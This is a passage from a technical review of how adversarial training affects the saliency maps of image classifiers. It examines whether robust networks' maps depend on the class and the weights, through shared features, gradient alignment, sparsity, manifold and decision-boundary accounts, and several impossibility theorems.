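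Several studies suggest that robust networks become more alike internally. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. After adversarial training, the networks in a pair overlapped more in which image changes they ignored, as did networks trained on different datasets. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) found that similarity between the layers of different architectures increased with the perturbation budget. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reports that adversarial training increased similarity between networks trained with different learning schemes.

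In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich tested whether such networks rely on the same parts of the input. Like Engstrom and colleagues, they adjusted a picture until one network's activations just before the logits matched those for a picture from another class. They then showed the adjusted picture to a second network trained with the same perturbation budget. The two networks' predictions for these pictures agreed more as the budget rose, on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

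This supports the idea that robust networks share features. But a robust network's adjusted pictures visibly contain parts of the target, so two robust networks could agree because both recognise visible features, even if they don't rely on exactly the same ones.

On ordinary photographs, the networks' predictions agreed less as robustness increased. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classification layer, and retraining this layer made the predictions more alike. So robust networks may share features but weight them differently in classification. If so, their explanation maps should be similar but not identical, and should differ most on images that the networks classify differently.

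Santos and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for similar maps, which builds on work by Etmann and colleagues. For a linear classifier with two classes and score $z \cdot x$, the saliency map is $z$, and the distance from image $x$ to the decision boundary is

$$\frac{|z \cdot x|}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

The distance is largest when $z$ points in the same direction as the image. Santos and colleagues argue that two equally robust networks must therefore have nearly the same map. But equal distances at one image don't imply similar maps. For the image $x = (1, 0)$, classifiers with $z_1 = (1, 1)$ and $z_2 = (1, -1)$ both have distance $1/\sqrt{2}$, but their maps are perpendicular. The argument holds if the distances match for every possible input, which is a much stronger condition than similar accuracy under attack.

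### Starting weights and perturbation budgets

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, show that equally robust networks can have maps with very different properties. They trained small networks on MNIST using seven ways of choosing the starting weights. They then altered the images slightly to change the input-gradient maps without changing the predictions, and compared the maps before and after using Kendall's rank correlation, which, like Spearman's, is 1 if the pixels keep the same ranking.

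The correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.20 for standard networks and from 0.01 to 0.55 for adversarially trained ones. Four of the robust networks had 93.6% accuracy under attack, but their correlations were 0.01, 0.01, 0.08 and 0.45. A training method that directly rewards stable maps narrowed the range to between 0.18 and 0.28.

These scores measure how stable a network's maps are when the input changes, not how similar two networks' maps are. But if two networks gave the same map for every image, the attack would affect both maps equally. So at least some of these robust networks must have different maps, unless the attack worked better on some networks than on others by chance. Ivankay and colleagues found that their stability estimates also depended on a smoothing setting in the attack, so the exact figures are uncertain.

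*Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that robust networks trained with different L2 perturbation budgets gave very different input-gradient maps of the same picture. In a skin image, the highlighted area moved towards the lesion as the budget increased. Santos and colleagues listed the same budget for all their robust networks, so their results may overstate how similar robust networks' maps are in general.

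### An experiment to separate the two readings

A better test of the two readings would train networks on the same photographs for two different tasks. Training more robust networks on the same task can't show which reading is right, because both readings predict similar maps. Each photograph could show an animal in a particular kind of scene. Half of the networks would learn to name the animal, and the other half would learn to name the scene. Each group would include standard and robust networks with several sets of starting weights.

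| Maps compared on the same photograph | If maps ignore the weights | If robust networks share features |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, different starting weights | Similar | Similar |
| Different tasks | Similar | Different |
| Trained network and fully random network | Similar | Different |

The animal and the scene would have to be statistically independent, so that a network couldn't use one to predict the other. A robust network could learn either task, unlike shuffled labels. The BlockMNIST results of Shah and colleagues support the shared-features explanation, because their robust networks' maps suppressed the uninformative patch. But those networks all learned the same kind of task. In the new experiment, the standard networks' maps would provide a baseline for how much maps should differ between tasks, and averaging each map over noisy copies of the photograph would keep speckle from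 exaggerating that difference.

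## Why would robust training change what a saliency map depends on?

Most saliency methods start from the input gradient, which adversarial training changes. Researchers have proposed that the training removes weak features from the gradient, makes it resemble the image, confines it to realistic changes in the image, or turns it towards the nearest decision boundary. They developed these accounts to explain why robust networks' maps look cleaner, not to predict how sensitive the maps are to class or weights. Predictions about that sensitivity have to be inferred from the mathematics, and nobody appears to have tested them directly.

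### Gradients that resemble the image

The distance formula behind Santos and colleagues' argument comes from Etmann and colleagues, who derive it for a two-class linear classifier. The score is $z \cdot x$, with no constant (bias) added, so the decision boundary is the set of images with $z \cdot x = 0$. Changing the image by $e$ changes the score by $z \cdot e$. For a change of a given length, this is largest when $e$ is parallel to $z$, where it equals $\lVert z \rVert \lVert e \rVert$. The shortest change that brings the score to zero therefore has length

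$$\lVert e \rVert = \frac{|z \cdot x|}{\lVert z \rVert} = \lVert x \rVert\,|\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and $z$. Since $z$ is also the input gradient, the distance to the boundary can only grow, for a given image, if the gradient points more closely along the image or directly away from it. Etmann and colleagues call the quantity on the right the alignment, so in this case robustness and alignment are equal.

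The equality weakens in three ways in a real network:

- With a bias $b$, the distance can exceed the alignment by up to $|b| / \lVert z \rVert$.
- With more than two classes, the distance depends on the gradient of the difference between two logits, but people usually explain a single logit.
- A deep network is only linear close to the image, and the boundary may lie further away.

Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven strengths of their gradient penalty. They attacked 1,000 images per network. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median robustness. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off. Within a single MNIST network, images with higher robustness also had higher alignment, but a single ImageNet network showed no visible relationship between the two. So the theory describes averages over ImageNet networks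 fairly well, but it can't explain why one photograph's map follows the picture more closely than another's.

Alignment could make maps for different classes alike, just as a shared resemblance to the picture's edges could. Suppose two classes' gradients, scaled to length 1, each have a cosine of $a$ with the image and are otherwise unrelated. Writing $\hat{x}$ for the image scaled to length 1,

$$u_1 = a\hat{x} + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,r_1, \qquad u_2 = a\hat{x} + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,r_2$$

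where $r_1$ and $r_2$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to the image and to each other. Every product except the first disappears, which leaves $u_1 \cdot u_2 = a^2$. If $a$ is 0.1, the two maps have a similarity of 0.01, which nobody would notice. If $a$ is 0.6, it is 0.36. These values are only illustrations, and the real ones depend on how the pixels are represented, because shifting or rescaling pixel values changes the alignment.

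The signs complicate this prediction. In the linear case without biases, each class's logit is the dot product of its gradient and the image. If two gradients have equal length and both have a cosine of 0.6 with the image, their logits are equal and the image lies on the boundary between the two classes. The table compares this case with two others, and its last column gives the distance to that boundary as a share of the image's length.

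| Cosine of class 1 with image | Cosine of class 2 with image | Similarity of the two maps | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.36 | 0.73 |

Robustness is greatest when the maps of competing classes are partly opposite. This suggests that alignment that comes from robustness should make their signed maps less alike, although a tester who took absolute values would see the picture's shapes in both. Alignment that all classes share with the same sign and strength would make even the signed maps more alike, but it adds nothing to robustness. Deep networks can depart from this pattern because their biases also help separate the classes.

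In Etmann and colleagues' ImageNet networks, the signs do vary. The product of the image and the predicted class's gradient had a median of about zero, so roughly half of these gradients pointed away from the image. Alignment rose because the products spread further from zero in both directions.

The same rule should also apply when the weights change. If two robust networks' maps each have a cosine of 0.6 with the image, their similarity would be at least 0.36 if the rest of each map were unrelated. In a fully random network, the gradient should look more like noise, which typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018, with a CIFAR-10 image. The similarity between a robust map and a random network's map would therefore be only about 0.01. Image alignment could thus make the maps of separately trained robust networks more alike, as Santos and colleagues observed, without keeping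 a network's map similar after its weights are randomised.

### Dropping weak features

An L-infinity attack can change every pixel at once, which makes it costly for a network to rely on many weak clues. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, show this for a linear classifier with score $w \cdot x$ and labels $y$ of +1 or −1. The classifier is right when the margin $y\,(w \cdot x)$ is positive. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example, the worst attack moves every input by $\epsilon$, here against the sign of $y w_i$. This gives

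$$y\,w \cdot (x + \delta) = y\,w \cdot x - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

The sum of absolute weights is the L1 norm, $\lVert w \rVert_1$. Adversarial training therefore adds an L1 penalty to the margin, with a strength equal to the perturbation budget.

A feature's strength here is the average of $y x_i$, after shifting the feature so that its averages for the two classes are opposite. With a budget of 0.1, a feature of strength 0.5 adds $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$ to the average worst-case margin per unit of weight. A feature of strength 0.05 adds $0.05 - 0.1 = -0.05$, so the classifier does better without it. Using more weak features doesn't help. A hundred of them, each with weight 1, add 5 to the average ordinary margin, but the attack subtracts 10. In ordinary training, there is no benefit to dropping them, because they are useful on unmodified images.

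Chalasani and colleagues prove a related result about a single training step. If a group of features is independent of the others given the label, its weights shrink on average whenever the budget exceeds the group's average strength, and they shrink faster when the gap is larger. The proof doesn't extend to the finished network. In a linear model, sparse weights produce sparse Integrated Gradients maps because each input's score is proportional to its weight.

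They then tested whether the effect extends to deep networks. They measured the sparsity of Integrated Gradients maps with the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a few pixels hold most of the importance. For comparison, they trained networks on clean data with an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights. The gains and accuracy losses are relative to a standard model without a penalty.

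| Data | Gini gain, adversarial | Gini gain, L1 on weights | Accuracy lost, adversarial | Accuracy lost, L1 on weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.57% | 1.51% |
| Mushroom (table) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Spambase (table) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The models for the two tables were linear apart from a final squashing function, and adversarial training and penalising the weights made their maps about equally sparse. The images needed deep networks, and there penalising the weights had much less effect. So sparse maps in deep networks don't simply follow from sparse weights.

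Lunk and colleagues offer a reason. When the budget is small, a network's score $f$ is nearly linear within it, so the largest change an L-infinity attack can cause is about

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx \epsilon\,\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_1$$

In a linear model the gradient is the weight vector, so penalising the gradient also penalises the weights. In a deep network, the penalty applies to the gradient at each image, and many different sets of weights can produce a sparse gradient.

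Their theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer and two classes. The number of training images and hidden units grows while the perturbation budget and the penalty on large weights shrink to zero at matched rates. In this limit, some sequence of the best networks approaches a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among such classifiers, has the smallest combined value of average L1 gradient norm and a measure of complexity. The theorem therefore describes which accurate classifier training selects in the limit, and doesn't cover a large fixed budget that reduces the network's accuracy. Its training objective matches that of ordinary adversarial training only for particular loss functions.

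For deep networks, Lunk and colleagues have experiments but no proof. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several budgets and five random seeds, and also measured ready-made ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered the average L1 norm of the gradient and increased the share of gradient values below a fixed threshold, even with small budgets that hardly affected accuracy. These two measures can't establish sparsity, because dividing every gradient value by ten would have the same effects without changing the map's pattern. Hoyer sparsity, which depends on the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm, isn't affected by such scaling, and it also rose with the budget.

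Training with an L2 budget did not raise Hoyer sparsity, which is consistent with the theory. In the linear model, an L2 attack reduces the margin by $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_2$. For a fixed $\lVert w \rVert_2$, the average margin is therefore largest when the weights are proportional to the features' strengths. The feature of strength 0.05 keeps a tenth of the weight of the feature of strength 0.5, rather than being dropped. If class sensitivity falls because features are dropped, L-infinity training should reduce it more than L2 training does.

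### Do the weak features separate similar classes?

Suppose one feature separates animals from vehicles with a strength of 0.5, and another separates cats from dogs with a strength of 0.05. A linear classifier trained adversarially with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 would keep only the first feature. Its saliency maps for "cat" and "dog" would become identical, while its map for "truck" would stay different. The identical maps would be accurate, because the classifier could no longer tell cats from dogs.

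This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that the class gradients of linearised robust networks form two groups, one for vehicles and one for animals. It fits less well with Wei and colleagues' finding that networks trained with larger budgets used features that overlapped less between classes. If larger budgets mainly removed the features that separate similar classes, overlap should have increased.

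Robust training may make the saliency maps of similar classes less alike, because the weak features it penalizes aren't necessarily the ones that separate those classes. Two breeds of terrier may differ in a high-contrast patch of fur, which robust training can leave in use. A faint background texture may help separate animals from vehicles, and the penalty removes it. Dropping features like this, which several classes share, would make those classes' maps less alike. Sparser maps also overlap less by chance.

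Chalasani et al. and Lunk et al. measured how sparse the gradients became, but sparsity scores don't show which distinctions disappeared. A direct check would estimate each feature's strength for each pair of classes, then compare the features that only the standard network uses. If those features mostly separated similar classes, the robust network should also confuse those classes more often on clean images.

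With many classes, it also matters which gradient is penalized. For their own training objective, Lunk and colleagues expect a penalty on the gradient of class $c$'s score at images of class $c$. This would directly make the "dog" map of a dog photograph sparse, but not the "cat" map of the same photograph. For ordinary adversarial training, they expect the penalty to fall on the gradient of the loss. Anything added equally to every logit cancels in that gradient, so the penalty can't remove it. The loss gradients can therefore be sparse even when the logit maps are dense and look much the same for every class.

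Two trained networks that drop the same weak features should have more similar maps, which would make the maps less sensitive to the weights. The theory also predicts that the gradient will be zero on many images far from the decision boundary. The maps for those images would be blank, and similarity scores are unreliable for blank maps.

### Gradients confined to realistic images

Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Realistic images are thought to occupy a thin, curved surface, called the image manifold, within the space of all possible images. Some small changes to a photograph, such as turning a dog's head, move along this surface, but most lead off it.

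Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, tested whether adversarial training keeps gradients close to the manifold. They trained an image generator on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and used it to compress and rebuild adversarial examples. They estimated each example's distance from the manifold by measuring its distance from the rebuilt version. This distance was smaller for robust networks than for standard ones, and it shrank further as the attacks used in training became stronger.

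The estimate may partly measure how smooth the gradients are, because generators of this kind tend to rebuild smooth patterns better than fine speckle. A smooth but unrealistic change could therefore seem close to the manifold.

Kim and colleagues conjecture that standard training tilts the decision boundary along directions in which the data hardly vary. If one input separates the classes well and another is almost constant, a network can put a large weight on the second with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. A tiny change to the second input will then change the prediction. On this account, adversarial training removes the tilt, so an attacker has to move the image towards the other class to change the prediction. They saw this in small networks that separated two clouds of points in a plane, where a stronger attack in training removed more of the tilt.

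*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* makes the connection exact for small amounts of noise. Let $\nabla_{\text{off}} f$ be the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. Random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel value changes the score by about $\nabla f \cdot u$, where $u$ is the noise. The average squared change is then $\sigma^2 \lVert \nabla f \rVert^2$ for all the noise, and $\sigma^2 \lVert \nabla_{\text{off}} f \rVert^2$ for the off-manifold part alone. Dividing one by the other gives

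$$\frac{\text{squared change from off-manifold noise}}{\text{squared change from all noise}} = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\text{off}} f \rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2}$$

A network that ignores off-manifold noise is therefore the same thing as a network whose gradient lies along the manifold.

Adversarial training defends against changes in every direction, but the paper argues that it reduces sensitivity more in off-manifold directions because of the effect on accuracy. The training images lie on the manifold, so a network can become insensitive to off-manifold changes without losing accuracy. Becoming insensitive to changes along the manifold lowers accuracy, because some of those changes turn one class into another. The paper supports this explanation with experiments but acknowledges that it has no rigorous proof.

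The experiments used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and estimated the manifold's directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. As robust training became stronger, sensitivity to off-manifold changes fell first, while sensitivity to changes along the manifold stayed about the same. With still stronger training, sensitivity to changes along the manifold fell too, and accuracy fell steeply with it. The pattern was consistent across three training methods.

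We can infer that class sensitivity might also change in two stages. Moderate robust training would mainly remove directions that have little to do with any class, so the distinctions between classes should remain. Excessive training would remove directions that separate the classes, so class sensitivity should fall along with accuracy. Testing only one large budget could therefore be misleading about robust training in general.

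The paper also proves that an ideal classifier, one that outputs the true probability of each class, has zero gradients in any part of the image that carries no information about the label. The researchers tested a related prediction by adding an uninformative letter "A" to MNIST images. Noise on the letter affected the standard network less than noise on the digit did, and this difference was much larger for the robust network.

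The informative part of an image is the same whichever class one explains, so an ideal classifier's "cat" and "truck" maps of a dog photograph would mark the same region. Comparing only the locations of the highest values would show a large overlap, even though the maps could differ in their signs and in the pattern inside the region. The theory also suggests why different robust networks' maps might agree. If training brings the networks closer to the same ideal classifier, their gradients should become more alike because the networks have learned the same thing.

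### How many dimensions a class occupies

Maps confined to a smaller space can be more alike even if they have nothing else in common. The cosine between two random directions in a space of $k$ dimensions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.018 in the full 3,072-dimensional CIFAR-10 space and 0.22 in a 20-dimensional space. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so confinement alone wouldn't raise the average signed similarity, but individual pairs of class maps would more often be noticeably alike or opposite.

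Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated how many dimensions networks' classes occupy. They defined a class region as all the images to which a network gives a probability above 0.9 for that class. To sample the region, they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted it to raise the class probability until it passed 0.9. They then measured how widely the samples spread:

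$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th of a set of perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in $n$ directions and not at all in the others, $d$ equals $n$.

A standard network's class regions had about 3,060 dimensions out of 3,072, while real photographs of a class had about 10 or 20, depending on the estimation method. Across 18 networks, the regions had fewer dimensions as accuracy under attack rose, but those of the most robust network still had about 250. Robust ImageNet networks showed a similar trend.

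The regions also differed between classes within the same network. In a network with 71% accuracy under attack, the region for "deer" had 80 dimensions and the region for "horse" had 140. Samples from these small regions looked recognisably like the animals, while samples from most other regions looked like noise. In a network with 43% accuracy under attack, all the regions had at least 1,397 dimensions and none of the samples were recognisable.

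Two features of the method may exaggerate the contrast. First, a tiny adjustment is enough to make a standard network confident, so its samples stay close to the random noise they started from, which already varies in every direction. Second, a probability of 0.9 is ordinary for a standard network, which often gives correctly classified images at least 0.95, but high for a robust one, which typically gives 0.6 to 0.7. The robust networks' regions may therefore be smaller partly because they contain only images classified with unusual confidence.

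Salvatore and colleagues didn't measure saliency maps, and their results are only indirectly related to them. The dimension of a class region is the number of ways an image can vary while the network stays confident, whereas a saliency map describes one direction of change at one photograph. Small regions also don't have to share directions. Ten regions of 250 dimensions could each use separate directions, because together they need only 2,500 of the 3,072 available, or they could all use the same 250. Comparing the directions of different classes' regions would show which is closer to the truth, and the differences between deer and horse suggest that an average over classes could hide a lot of variation.

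A smaller region means that adversarial training has made the network more selective about which inputs it assigns to the class. This matters for weight sensitivity because the selectivity is learned, so randomising the weights should destroy it.

### Gradients perpendicular to the decision boundary

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) argues that a good explanation should describe the nearest decision boundary, since that is where the prediction would change. For a linear classifier with two classes, the input gradient is always perpendicular (normal) to the boundary. In a deep ReLU network, the boundary consists of many flat pieces, and the gradient at an image may be normal to the extension of a piece that isn't nearby.

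Robustness can reduce this error. Suppose that moving the image a short distance changes the saliency map by at most $\lambda$ times that distance. If $x'$ is the nearest boundary point and lies within the range where this holds, the map $g(x)$ and the boundary's normal $n$, which they take to be the map at $x'$, satisfy

$$\lVert n - g(x) \rVert \le \lambda\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The bound is useful when maps are stable enough to make $\lambda$ small. The bound also depends on the distance to the decision boundary. Adversarial training increases that distance, so robustness helps only if $\lambda$ falls by more than the distance grows.

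Wang and colleagues compared maps at the original image with maps based on the nearest boundary point that any of several attacks found. The boundary version of Integrated Gradients used that point as its baseline. They tested ResNet-50 networks on 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The table gives the L2 distance between the two maps.

| Training | Input gradient | Integrated Gradients |
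|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.48 | 17.07 |
| Robust, L2 budget 3.0 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Robust, L-infinity budget 4/255 | 2.25 | 1.74 |
| Robust, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 1.61 | 1.45 |

The distances between maps are much smaller for the robust networks, but distance depends on the size of the gradients as well as their direction. Lunk and colleagues found that robust networks have smaller gradients, and shrinking both maps tenfold would cut the distance tenfold without changing the angle between them. Cosine similarity depends only on that angle, so it would show how much of the improvement isn't due to smaller gradients.

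Having more than two classes creates another difficulty. The boundary between classes $c$ and $j$ is where their logits are equal, so its normal is $\nabla S_c - \nabla S_j$. Wang and colleagues used the gradient of $S_c$ alone, which includes any component common to the gradients of all the logits. A logit map can therefore stay almost the same between the image and the boundary without being normal to the boundary.

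If a robust network's maps followed the true normals, the maps for two neighbouring classes would be exact opposites, and their absolute values would be identical. A third class would have a different boundary and could have a quite different map. Changing the weights moves the boundaries, so randomising the weights should also change the maps. Two separately trained networks should have similar maps only where their nearest boundaries face the same way.

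## Is a conflict between robustness and interpretability unavoidable?

Several papers prove that some desirable properties of classifiers and explanations can't always hold at the same time. Some of these proofs are about robust predictions and others are about robust explanations, so they don't show that the saliency maps of robust networks must become less sensitive to class or weights.

### Stable maps can be empty, but needn't be

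Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the max-sensitivity of an explanation method $\Phi$ as the largest change in its map within a distance $r$ of the image $x$:

$$\max_{\lVert y - x \rVert \le r} \lVert \Phi(f, y) - \Phi(f, x) \rVert$$

Here $f$ is the network's score. An explanation method that returned the same picture for every image, class and set of weights would be useless but would still get a perfect score of zero.

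Yeh and colleagues therefore use a second measure, infidelity. It is the average squared error when someone uses the map to predict how the score responds to a change $I$ in the image:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot \Phi(f,x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both measures as standard.

A useful map can also be perfectly stable across images. If the score for class $c$ is $w_c \cdot x$, the input gradient is $w_c$ for every image, so its max-sensitivity is zero. Its infidelity is also zero, because a perturbation $I$ changes the score by exactly $I \cdot w_c$. Yet the map changes whenever the class or the weights change. Max-sensitivity does not limit these changes, because it only compares maps of different images for one network and one class.

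Deep networks aren't linear, but their maps can also become more stable and more faithful together. Yeh and colleagues prove that averaging maps over nearby images, as SmoothGrad does, gives a max-sensitivity no higher than the average max-sensitivity at those images. The reason is that the difference between two averages is an average of differences, some of which may cancel. A second theorem limits the infidelity of the averaged map to

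$$\frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

times the average infidelity nearby. $C_1$ is small if the network's response to $I$ varies much less between nearby images than the map's predictions do. $C_2$ is small if the map's errors at nearby images have different signs and cancel. The bound is only meaningful if $C_1$ is below 1/4, and it guarantees an improvement only if the whole factor is below 1. If $C_1$ is 0.01, for example, $C_2$ must be below 0.8.

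On MNIST, smoothing cut the input gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Infidelity rose again with much wider smoothing. Subhash and colleagues likewise conclude that stability and faithfulness can conflict but don't have to.

Yeh and colleagues also replaced the last layer of a ResNet-50 with random weights. The signed rank correlation between the old and new input-gradient maps was 0.17 without smoothing and 0.10 with it. With absolute values, it was 0.57 and 0.62, respectively. So smoothing made the maps more stable but didn't clearly make them less sensitive to the weights, at least on this standard network.

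Another of their theorems concerns robust predictions. For two classes, the logistic loss and a twice-differentiable score, they prove that

$$\text{adversarial loss} \le \text{ordinary loss} + \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla f \rVert_* + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \lVert \nabla^2 f(x+\delta) \rVert$$

The starred norm is the dual of the attack's norm, such as the L1 norm for an L-infinity attack. The last term measures the score's curvature. The proof expands the score to second order and uses the fact that the logistic loss can't rise by more than the score changes. With less curvature, the gradient varies less between nearby images and predicts changes in the score better, so both measures improve.

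The theorem doesn't prove that adversarial training reduces curvature, because training can lower the left side without lowering the right. It also doesn't strictly cover ReLU networks, which aren't twice differentiable everywhere. But on MNIST, an adversarially trained network had lower max-sensitivity and infidelity with all eight explanation methods. For gradient times input, max-sensitivity fell from 2.32 to 0.21 and infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. Smaller gradients probably explain some of this drop, because the maps must not have been scaled to equal length. Two maps of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart, and max-sensitivity reached 2.32.

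### When an explanation has to jump

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that recourse sensitivity and continuity can be incompatible in an explanation. Recourse sensitivity means that if a person could get a good enough outcome by changing their input by at most a distance $\delta$, the map must point in a direction that achieves this. Continuity means that the map never jumps as the input changes.

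Suppose the score is $f(x) = x^2$, and someone wants to raise it by at least 1 but can move $x$ by at most 2. Moving right by 2 raises the score by $(x+2)^2 - x^2 = 4x + 4$, which is enough if $x$ is at least −0.75. By symmetry, moving left works if $x$ is at most 0.75.

| Position | Moves that work | What the map must be |
|---|---|---|
| $x < -0.75$ | Left | Negative |
| $-0.75 \le x \le 0.75$ | Left or right | Anything except zero |
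| $x > 0.75$ | Right | Positive |

A continuous map that changes from negative to positive must pass through zero, and here it can only do so in the middle range, where zero isn't allowed. The input gradient, $2x$, is continuous and fails at $x = 0$, where it equals zero. This suggests that no change would help, although moving by 2 in either direction raises the score from 0 to 4.

Something similar can happen with pictures. Fokkema and colleagues built a classifier that accepts a profile picture if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and the background is large enough. When the two are equally bright, the gradient is zero at every pixel, so the map is blank, even though darkening the background would help get the picture accepted.

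The general theorem makes three mild assumptions. The person's benefit depends only on the scores before and after the change. For some pair of scores, moving from the first to the second is good enough, but staying at the first is not. The possible inputs include a line segment longer than $\delta$ along which the person can move. Under these assumptions, there is a continuous function for which no explanation method meets both demands. The proof builds a one-dimensional function with the same problem as $x^2$ and places it along the segment.

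This theorem is about robust explanations and doesn't assume that the classifier's predictions are robust. It also doesn't apply when the inputs that get the desired class form a convex set, because each input then has a single nearest point in that set, and the arrow to that point changes continuously and provides recourse. A linear two-class classifier meets this condition however robust it is. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people a set of useful directions instead of a single one.

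Recourse requires a map that depends on the function. At $x = 3$, increasing $x$ raises $x^2$ but lowers $-x^2$, so a map that was the same for both functions would give the wrong direction to someone trying to raise one of them.

### Maps that agree across networks

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is more relevant to weight sensitivity. It proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear (carry overlapping information). The computer-checked proof is four lines long and assumes only that equally good models can rely on different features (the Rashomon property).

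Suppose two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always have the same value. Networks with scores $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ agree on every real image, but their gradients are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. Any map that is the same for both networks must be wrong about at least one of them. Faithful maps must therefore differ when networks use different features, so the theorem is an argument for weight sensitivity.

Robust training can remove the conflict by making the networks themselves more alike. A third network with the score $x_1 + x_2$ gives the same results on real images. If both pixels have the value $v$, an L2 attack has to move the image by $|v|$ to bring either of the first two scores to zero, but by $1.41|v|$ for the third. L2 training therefore favours the third network, and separate training runs could all produce the map $(1, 1)$ without losing faithfulness. An L-infinity attack needs a change of $|v|$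 in all three cases, so L-infinity training favours none of them.

### Robust decisions are harder to change

Krishna and colleagues do study robust predictions. They compared standard and adversarially trained models on three tables of personal data:

- German Credit, with 1,000 credit applicants.
- Adult, with 48,842 people whose income the model classifies as above or below $50,000.
- COMPAS, with 18,876 defendants released on bail.

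They trained logistic regression models and small neural networks with budgets from 0 to 0.3, then used several methods to suggest changes meant to give people a better decision. As the budget increased, the suggested inputs were farther from the originals and a smaller share of the suggestions worked. That share averaged zero for budgets above 0.2, but the searches had limited resources, so successful changes may still have existed.

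Their theorems are weaker than these results. For linear models, they bound how far the standard and robust weights can drift apart during training, and use that bound to derive an upper limit on how much more recourse can cost on the standard model than on the robust one. This doesn't prove that recourse costs more on the robust model. The bound on the weights also grows with the square root of the number of features, so it would be looser for images. The theorem on validity favours the standard model only if its scores for the two suggested inputs are close enough, which was true of more than 90% of the test cases.

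Some increase in the change needed to alter a prediction follows from the definition of robustness. If no change smaller than $\epsilon$ alters a prediction, any change that does must be at least that large. This is a real conflict for someone who has to change their application to get a loan, but it doesn't make explanations less specific to the class. In a linear two-class model, for example, moving the decision boundary further away lengthens the shortest change that alters the prediction without affecting its direction.

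### Smaller maps and robust maps

Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, derive a trade-off for the maps themselves. Their method, RelEx, treats a map $m$ as a mask with values between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the image. RelEx searches for a small mask that still lets the network recognise the class in noisy copies of the image. An extra term penalises masks that leave out evidence for the class.

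Let $s$ be how much the loss can rise before the masked image loses its class, and let $\alpha$ be how far the original image can move before this happens. Lim and colleagues assume that the loss is nearly quadratic over small distances, and prove that

$$\alpha \ge \frac{s}{\lVert m \rVert_1} \cdot \frac{2}{G}$$

where $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values and $G$ depends on the size of the loss gradient and how quickly it changes. The idea is that a pixel with a mask value of 0.1 passes on only a tenth of any change. A smaller mask therefore guarantees more robustness if $s$ and $G$ stay the same.

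But a smaller mask also shows the network less of the image, which tends to raise the loss and reduce $s$. This is a plausible reason for a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Lim and colleagues instead derive the accuracy side of the trade-off from an upper limit on the loss that grows with $\lVert m \rVert_1$. That doesn't support their conclusion, because a higher limit on the loss isn't evidence of higher accuracy.

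The theorem concerns robust explanations of a network that is already trained. It doesn't require the maps to ignore the class, and one of the experiments suggests that the maps do depend on it. Lim and colleagues took 400 CIFAR-10 images from one class and, using a standard ResNet-18, made a map of each image for all ten classes. On the masked image, the network gave the class being explained a probability close to 1, whichever class it was. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the same mask couldn't produce this result for two classes, so the maps must have differed.

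The ten maps may not have differed much, however. Small changes can switch a standard network's prediction, and the researchers didn't measure how similar the maps were. The network's confidence in nine classes that weren't in the picture also suggests that the masks sometimes exploited its weaknesses instead of finding evidence.

### Which images should have similar maps?

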